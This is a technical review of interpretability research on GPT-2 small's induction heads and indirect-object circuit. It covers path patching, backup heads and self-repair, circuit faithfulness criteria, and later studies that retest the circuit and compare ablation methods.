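### The copying mechanism and its share of the work

The copying mechanism is well supported. Heads that find the previous occurrence of a token and promote whatever came next exist in transformers of many sizes, and removing them from small models harms prediction in the expected way. They are also part of larger circuits, including the one GPT-2 small uses to predict a name, and later statistical tests of circuits include an induction circuit. The textbook circuit, with one previous-token head and one induction head, is only a first approximation. It captured about a third of the effect in models small enough to check, and fuller versions needed longer matches, help from other first-layer heads and, for one head, a second function.

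Later work revised how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that in trained models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads has little effect on few-shot tasks as long as the strongest FV heads remain. Induction heads still matter more than FV heads for the decrease in loss over a long text in most of the models they tested, though the difference is smaller in larger models.

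Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing them as the model trains and checking whether function vector (FV) heads still develop. If FV heads failed to form, Olsson and colleagues would have been right that induction heads are essential to in-context learning in large models, though not for the reason they gave. Induction heads would be essential because FV heads need them to develop.

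## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and its authors' own tests

Induction heads are also one part of a much larger circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model has to avoid "John", the subject. The researchers traced this behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads and proposed a role for each. They also set out criteria for judging a circuit and reported where their own circuit fell short of them.

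### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues made the prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled in with common first names, places and objects. Each prompt contains the indirect object (IO) once and the subject twice, at positions they label S1 and S2. The model predicts the next word at the final "to", labelled END. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference between the indirect object and the subject averaged 3.56, enough to make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3 per cent of the prompts.

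They proposed that the model follows a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Other rules, such as finding the most recent name and outputting the other one, would give the same answers on the 15 templates. The case for the algorithm therefore depends on what the heads do.

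| Class of head | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the token after S1, that the subject came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Detect at S2 that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing at S2 by using the previous-token heads' records |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this information to END and steer the name movers away from the subject |
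| Name mover | 3 | Attend from END to the remaining name and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains only attention heads, and the MLP layers stayed intact in all the main experiments. Removing the first MLP layer made the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Removing all the later MLP layers together did the same, with a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore need the MLP layers to do the task, but the explanation doesn't cover how those layers work.

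### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not how it affects the output. An S-inhibition head, for example, might act on the logits directly or change where a name mover attends. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to test these routes separately. It requires a sender (one head), a receiver (such as the query of a later head) and two prompts. The original prompt is an example of the task. The new prompt uses the same template but with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and the prompt has no clear answer.

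1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its value from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, but let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original prompt a last time and overwrite only the receiver with the saved value. Everything after the receiver computes normally.
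4. Record the change in the logit difference, and average over at least 200 pairs of prompts.

Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the sender can't influence the receiver through a third head. It can still influence the receiver through an MLP layer, so a "direct" effect here is one that doesn't pass through another attention head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any set of paths from the input to the output.

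### Working back from the logits

The search began at the output, where path patching from each head to the logits produced a large drop for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this in two ways. First, they found that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Second, they took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP layer, and applied the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that position. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The second test is good evidence for the label "name mover", since it tests copying separately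 from attention and includes a comparison with other heads.

Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These negative name movers attend to names and lower their logits. Reversing the sign of the OV matrix gave them a copy score of 98 per cent, against 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues did not know why a model would have heads that lower the logit of the right answer, but speculated that they hedge against high-loss mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that 10.7 has a more general function. When earlier layers already predict a token that occurs in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", this helps the model avoid predicting a second "love". The mechanism accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions for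 ordinary web text, so the head's lowering of name logits was mostly a side effect of this general function.

Wang and colleagues then worked backward to find what makes the name movers choose the right name. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched together, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues called the four "S-inhibition heads". These heads attend mainly to S2, and their output could signal either the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the name in that place").

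To find out whether the four heads' output carries the repeated name or the position of its first mention, the researchers replaced that output with the heads' output on altered prompts. Changing the order from Mary, John, John to John, Mary, John keeps the repeated name but moves its first mention. Using random names in the original pattern changes the repeated name but keeps its first mention in the same position.

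| Repeated name in the altered prompt | Same place as S1 | Place of the indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are logit differences on the original prompt. A change of place does more damage than a change of name. A simple sum fits all six values with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

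$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the swapped one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. So the heads mostly transmit a pointer to the subject's first mention, a detail that the three-step algorithm doesn't include. The pointer seems to be relative, since lengthening the opening without changing the distance from S1 to S2 left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56).

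The S-inhibition heads don't attend to S1, so some earlier head must supply the pointer. Path patching into their values revealed four heads active at S2. Two of them (0.1 and 3.0) attend to S1, and Wang and colleagues named them duplicate-token heads. The other two (5.5 and 6.9) attend to the token after S1, as induction heads would, and path patching into the keys of these two led to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which were not used in the search, all six heads ranked at or near the top for the attention pattern their label implies. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with altered positions did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them with altered names in the same positions did less than 8 per cent as much. This fits the claim that these heads supply the pointer.

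The labels are less secure in this part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time to check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy positions. They also did not analyse the weights of the induction heads. An induction head normally helps to predict the token it attends to, but here its output works as a pointer, and they did not investigate how. They labelled three other heads, which act on the keys of the S-inhibition heads, "fuzzy" because their attention was harder to interpret. They classed one of these, head 0.10, as a duplicate-token head although it did not show the expected pattern on random tokens.

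### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues removed all three known name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before now wrote the answer. They added eight of these to the circuit as backup name movers, using a 2 per cent threshold that they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and the other two mostly to mentions of the subject.

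The negative heads also made up for some of the loss. They pushed the right name down less than before, and 10.7 even began to push it up slightly. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the compensation on this task to the two negative heads. Copy suppression explains this, because these heads have nothing to suppress if nothing has copied "Mary" into the prediction. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when a name mover has already copied it, so removing the name mover makes them attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

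Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and might teach it to cope with missing heads. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways:

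- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher ablates the layer and lets everything downstream respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may break later layers as well. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. Late MLP layers that normally reduce the preferred answer's logit also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

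This is a problem for judging components by ablation. A researcher who only removed the name movers and saw a 5 per cent drop might conclude that they hardly matter, although they write most of the answer in the intact model. Searching again after removing them finds the backups, but the results describe a damaged network. It is debatable whether heads that do little until the name movers are removed belong in an explanation of how the model normally works.

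The problem extends beyond name prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, and measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such compensation in many later heads, but it was partial and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Some of it comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup component, because removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. They estimate that this accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the repair. Their results also cast doubt on the word "backup", because on more varied text those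 heads sometimes move names even when no head has been removed.

Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair ruins circuit analysis. Drawing a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when their measured effect is greatly reduced. This is a fair defence where repair is partial, but it doesn't help with the name movers, because the model compensates almost completely when they are removed.

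Newer models may pose a related problem. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated. The correction grows with the strength of the earlier layer's output, so ablating a layer probably removes some of the correction too. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so findings about repair in GPT-2 may only partly apply to newer models.

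### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After the surprise with the backup heads, Wang and colleagues wanted a more systematic way to check for missing parts. They ran the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average. They took this average over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over the original prompts would still carry the information that some name had occurred twice. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. The circuit is faithful if

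$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's 3.56.

A toy case shows why that isn't enough. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which run side by side, and the model gives the right answer if either one *or* the other delivers it. Then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only $C_1$ leaves out half of what the model does. To expose the omission, one removes the same parts from the circuit and the model and compares them again. A circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its nodes,

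$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and we remove all of it, nothing remains of the circuit, while the model carries on with $C_2$. The gap is then large.

Minimality guards against the opposite fault, unnecessary parts. In the toy case, removing one node $v$ from $C_1$ makes no difference as long as $C_2$ is there to cover for it, so a simple ablation would wrongly dismiss the node. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the tester to remove other nodes first. A circuit is minimal if for every node $v$ there is some set $K$ of other nodes for which

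$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With $K = C_2$, removing $v$ destroys the behaviour, and the node earns its place.

The conflict between these criteria also affects automatic searches. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one input to each "or" junction, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will tend to discard backups. The paper proposes searching by both noising and denoising, because noising alone misses some of the "or" connections.

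All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some only narrowly. With the other S-inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For the backup head 9.0, even with the most favourable set $K$ that Wang and colleagues report, removal lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1 per cent of the model's original score.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 nodes have about 67 million subsets. The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then used a greedy search, which builds $K$ one node at a time by sampling a few nodes at random and adding the one that widens the gap most. This search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the intact model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from different classes. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token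 head, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

A search for the worst case will find some bad sets in almost any approximate explanation, so the figure of 3.09 means little without a comparison. Wang and colleagues compared the full circuit with a "naive" circuit of 13 heads that has no backup or negative name movers. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, probably because it omits both heads that help and heads that hurt, and the two omissions roughly cancel in the average. The naive circuit was less complete when tested with random subsets and whole-class removals. Under the greedy search, which was the hardest test, the two circuits did about equally badly, even though the full circuit's 13 extra heads capture real redundancy in the model.

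Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training programme on AI alignment, used toy examples to show that the formulas themselves have faults. Suppose node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit with all three nodes counts as faithful, complete and minimal. It counts as minimal because removing either constant node alone changes the sum. But A by itself also meets all three criteria. The minimality test checks nodes individually, so it misses a useless group. Completeness includes faithfulness as the case where $K$ is empty, so a circuit can fail the completeness test because it contains a harmful extra node, and pass once that node is removed.

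### Sentences designed to fool the model

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the indirect object should cause errors. They inserted an irrelevant sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. A person would still expect John to give the drink to Mary. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

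| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The prediction could have failed, because under the rival rule, "output the name that did not come last", the extra mention of Mary should not change the answer: John is still the last name before the blank. The control also rules out the possibility that any extra sentence would cause errors.

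The effect is smaller than the three-step algorithm predicts, however. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would discard both and should do no better than chance at choosing between them. It still preferred the right name about 77 per cent of the time, so it must be using something besides the count of repetitions. Wang and colleagues observed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second mention of the indirect object as well as to S2, but they say they do not fully understand what happens on these prompts.

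They also concede that someone could have found such simple sentences without the circuit, with enough effort. The experiment tests the algorithm more than the 26 heads, since any other set of heads that discarded repeated names would lead to the same prediction. Testing the heads themselves requires looking inside the model while it processes prompts that break the algorithm's assumptions, as Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later did.

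## The indirect object circuit retested from 2023 to 2026

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the 26-head circuit on prompts that its algorithm should not be able to solve. The DoubleIO prompts add a second mention of the indirect object ("Mary was happy"), and the TripleIO prompts add a third. Wang and colleagues had sometimes fooled the full model with sentences like the DoubleIO prompts. The 2024 paper compared the full model with the circuit alone on 200 prompts of each kind.

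| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions made the task harder for the model but hardly affected the circuit. A faithful circuit would have got worse along with the model.

### Why the circuit did better than the model

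In the full model, duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 respond about equally to the second mention of either name. S-inhibition head 8.6 then splits its attention between the two repeated names, so part of its output steers the name movers away from the correct name.

This conflict does not arise in the published circuit. Only the subject repeats in the original prompts, so the circuit's only path into the duplicate-token heads starts at the subject's second mention. To test the circuit, researchers ablate everything else, including the same heads' response to the second "Mary". As a result, only information about the subject reaches the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers avoid the subject every time, whichever names repeat in the prompt. This behavior, which Nainani and colleagues call "S2 hacking", is a by-product of the test and does not occur in the full model.

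To find out what the model does on the new prompts, they repeated the path patching and found the same heads, with no new name movers. For DoubleIO, they added ten edges to the circuit so that the second mention of the indirect object could reach the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and the logit difference fell to 1.62. For TripleIO, adding twenty edges lowered it to 0.97. Both values are a little under 80 per cent of the model's, so the larger circuits explain the model better even though they do worse at the task.

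Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, but the claim also covers the edges, and the original edges give a wrong picture of the model on these prompts. The larger circuits also don't explain how the model chooses when both names repeat. It does better when the indirect object comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. The researchers propose that the choice happens in this head, but they did not work out the mechanism.

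### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already examined how much a faithfulness score owes to the ablation. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons or features)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
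- what value to put in
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. That test preserves all the connections between heads in the circuit, including ones that the circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues varied the test and measured the effect on the original score of 87 per cent.

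| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample from single prompts instead of using a mean | Lower (statistically clear for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Take the mean over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than when the indirect object comes first |
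| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last change can alter the score even when the model's and circuit's outputs stay the same. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives the circuit a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5.

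The change from nodes to edges is the most damaging, because the original claim is about edges and there is little doubt that the test should be too. In the version that best matches that claim, the median is well over 100 per cent, which means the isolated circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the whole model does. The connections outside the circuit must on balance reduce that advantage, and the published account doesn't describe them.

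Miller and colleagues also found that scores vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Those extremes probably come from prompts on which the model scores the two names almost equally, since dividing by a near-zero difference gives a huge ratio, but this hardly explains the wide spread in the middle half.

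They argue that some of these differences are unavoidable because the ablation partly determines the task. Their example uses Tracr, which compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the researcher knows exactly what the network computes. One such program reports what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. The only information the program uses from one edge of this network is each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling preserves this information and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas setting the edge to zero removes the information and makes the edge look essential. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for everything needed to produce the right name, including whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over prompts with three unrelated names leaves that part in place and tests only the choice between names.

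This argument accounts for some of the spread in the scores, since it explains why zero and mean ablation may properly give different circuits. It doesn't explain why the score should depend on the number of prompts in the mean or on whether averaging comes before or after dividing, since neither changes the question in any useful way.

### Three strict tests and a comparison with random circuits

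A score of 87 per cent is also hard to judge without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) supplied comparisons for six circuits. Two were Tracr programs. The others were an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, the indirect object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year, and a "docstring" circuit that a four-layer transformer uses to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

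Each of their three strict tests has the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal and checks for evidence against it.

*Equivalence* means that the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ do better than each other about equally often. If $s$ is the score on a random prompt, the assumption is

$$\left|\,P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1 .$$

The circuit should therefore win on between 40 and 60 per cent of prompts. The indirect object circuit won on 24 per cent.

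Shi and colleagues tested *independence* by removing the circuit and scoring what remained of the model. If the circuit performed the task by itself, the remainder's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it. They measured the relation between the two scores, then shuffled the pairings many times to see how often chance produced one as strong. For the indirect object circuit this happened about 1 per cent of the time, so some relevant information must lie outside the circuit.

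*Minimality* means that every edge in the circuit matters more than a useless edge would. There is no list of useless edges to compare against, so the researchers added a random path to the indirect object circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score, repeating this 10,000 times. An edge of the original circuit counts as necessary if removing it changes the score by more than in 90 per cent of these trials.

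| Circuit | Does better than the model on | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | (same performance) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% of prompts | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The ticks in the paper's results table must mark passed tests, although the caption defines them as rejections of the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is that a circuit is ideal, so rejecting it means failing the test, and the appendix counts *retaining* it as a pass on the independence test. If the caption were right, the Tracr circuits would have failed every test and the indirect object circuit would have passed them all. The table and main text both count the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction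 and Tracr circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges stand out from random ones.

Some of the failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores below the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 1 per cent below the model on every prompt would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. A circuit may also pass only because there was too little data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

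Differences between the tests may partly explain why the minimality result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that all 26 heads passed. Wang and colleagues tested individual heads, and they could first remove other heads that might cover for the one being tested. Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, so an edge that matters only as a backup would look unnecessary. Still, when they removed the least important edges one after another, they could remove about 20 per cent with little effect on faithfulness, and about half in the greater-than circuit.

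The indirect object circuit did much better in the comparison with random circuits, which Shi and colleagues built from random paths between input and output. It was significantly more faithful than these circuits even when they contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size will almost certainly lack a few of the edges that matter, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. It is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found important edges, but little evidence about the role of each head.

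Removing the circuit also did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. But when the researchers patched in values from corrupted prompts, removing the entire model did less harm than removing the circuit. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the harm from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

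uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases instead of the average. They compared all the next-token probabilities of the model, $M(t)$, with those of the circuit, $C(t)$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token $t$. They resampled everything outside the circuit from corrupted prompts and tested a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts.

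When the corrupted prompt mentioned the same place and object as the clean one, as in the original dataset, the average divergence was 0.59 and the largest was 8.83. The paper lists ten of the worst cases, and their prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top prediction is Stephen, while the circuit's is Jacob by a wide margin. In all ten cases, the model predicts the correct name and the circuit repeats the subject.

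When the corrupted prompt could have any place and object, the average rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. In eight of the ten worst cases, the circuit's first choice was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that changing the place and object should not matter, because none of the roles proposed for the heads depends on either. For the heads, this is a fair answer to the objection that the test removes more information than the circuit was meant to do without. But the comparison also covers every word in the vocabulary, whereas the original claim was about the choice between two names.

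The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The evidence is thin. Among the ten worst cases in the looser test, four involve a kiss and two a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball. The dataset contained only eight objects, and the researchers did not look for the components responsible. The greater-than circuit held up much better. With matched prompts its largest divergence was 0.60, and even in its ten worst cases its top prediction was a valid year.

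The object can also affect how often the model itself fails, so prompts that differ only in the object are not interchangeable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts with eight objects. The model failed 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" and 19 of the other 255. In five runs with different random prompts, its failure rate on "the keys" ranged from 75 to 93.3 per cent. The paper counts any continuation other than the right name as a failure, so the model may often have written some other word instead of the wrong name.

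A search for the cause of the failures found a learned feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", that was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Removing it did not help, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. In four of the five runs, a different feature had the strongest association with failure.

### Different circuits for different wordings

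If the circuit depends on the wording, a circuit found on one version of the task may fail on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven versions of the indirect object task, which differed for example in the number of people or between active and passive sentences. They ran an automatic search on 600 prompts of each version and tested the resulting circuits on 200 new prompts. For versions $i$ and $j$, they calculated how much worse the borrowed circuit $C_i$ did on version $j$ than that version's own circuit $C_j$:

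$$\text{shortfall} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ the test prompts. The transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than sampling noise could explain.

In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of versions transferred in only one direction and one in neither. Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways, 86 one way and 7 not at all. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other, so it is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than a failure in both directions. The circuits also come from an automatic search, which adds some variation, and include only the top 5 per cent of edges.

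This need not conflict with Nainani and colleagues' finding that all 26 heads were reused, because the heads can stay the same while the important connections between them change. In their study, the original circuit was unfaithful on the DoubleIO prompts until they added edges.

A circuit with high faithfulness can still be a mixture of mechanisms, which someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake for one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.1 8B by combining two unrelated tasks, simple addition and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60). It shared 15 per cent of its edges with only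 the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the box circuit and 28 per cent with both.

The original dataset may be such a mixture, since it combines prompts that name the indirect object first with prompts that name the subject first. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 small answers correctly. These circuits cluster by the order of the names, and the algorithm differs between the two orders. That fits the higher scores Miller and colleagues found when the subject comes first. A circuit averaged over both orders may not exactly describe what the model does in either one.

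### The negative heads on ordinary text

Researchers improved one part of the original account when they used text other than the name prompts. McDougall and colleagues tested their copy-suppression explanation of negative head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of the web text used to train GPT-2.

The head's weights supported the account. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7 per cent, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to it more strongly than to any other. The second result could mean only that the head matches similar vectors, so the researchers repeated that test with the token itself in place of the prediction and found a much weaker match.

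They then disabled everything in the head except copy suppression. The restricted head could use only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower their logits. To see how much of the head's effect remained, they calculated

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, either with the restricted head or with the head's direct effect replaced by its mean. This is the source of the 76.9 per cent figure. In the 1 per cent of cases where ablating the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1 per cent.

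The new label therefore passed a test on text that nobody had chosen to suit it, and we know how much it leaves unexplained. Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging remains possible, however. Without the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head does make the model more cautious. McDougall and colleagues, who explain what the head does, still list reduced overconfidence as one of three possible reasons why training produces such heads.

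### Thousands of analyses of the same task

The studies so far changed one or a few choices at a time, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) changed seven together. The motive was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale registered the plan and the thresholds for success before running the main experiment, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

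The grid covered GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It combined seven ways of scoring edges, 22 combinations of ablation and corrupted prompts, two versions of the prompt, five random samples of prompts, four measures of a circuit's quality and three thresholds for its size:

$$7 \times 22 \times 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 18{,}480 .$$

Every option came from a published implementation. One way of scoring edges crashed in the software, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each gave a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread. There were nine different statements. If $n_c$ specifications led to statement $c$ and $N$ is the total, the chance that two specifications disagree is

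$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(n_c - 1)}{N\,(N-1)} .$$

In 73.2 per cent of pairs, the two specifications led to different statements, compared with about 89 per cent if all nine statements were equally common. The most common statement, with 41.1 per cent of the specifications, placed the behaviour in a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5 per cent, placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits had only 4 per cent of their edges in common. Agreeing on one choice in advance would not solve the problem, because even with the most influential choice, the measure of quality, fixed, 59.4 per cent of pairs still led to different statements.

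Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, though. About 2,700 of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and all of these led to the same statement, evidently the "early layers" one. About 2,500 others had ten edges. The contrast between early and late layers is therefore largely a contrast between huge circuits and tiny ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.5 per cent. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 42.3 per cent of the time, so the search was finding something real. This advantage held for circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits were more consistent, because a random circuit of that size touches so many components that it nearly always leads to the same statement.

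An analyst would probably not defend all these circuits either. Accuracy rose with circuit size from about 51 to 95 per cent, so the smallest circuits, a third of the total, did hardly better than guessing between two names. Mahale's threshold rule rejected 78 per cent of the circuits judged by how well they perform alone, but almost none of those judged by the damage from removing them. Circuits judged by removal damage make up half of the final sample, although Shi and colleagues had found that measure unreliable.

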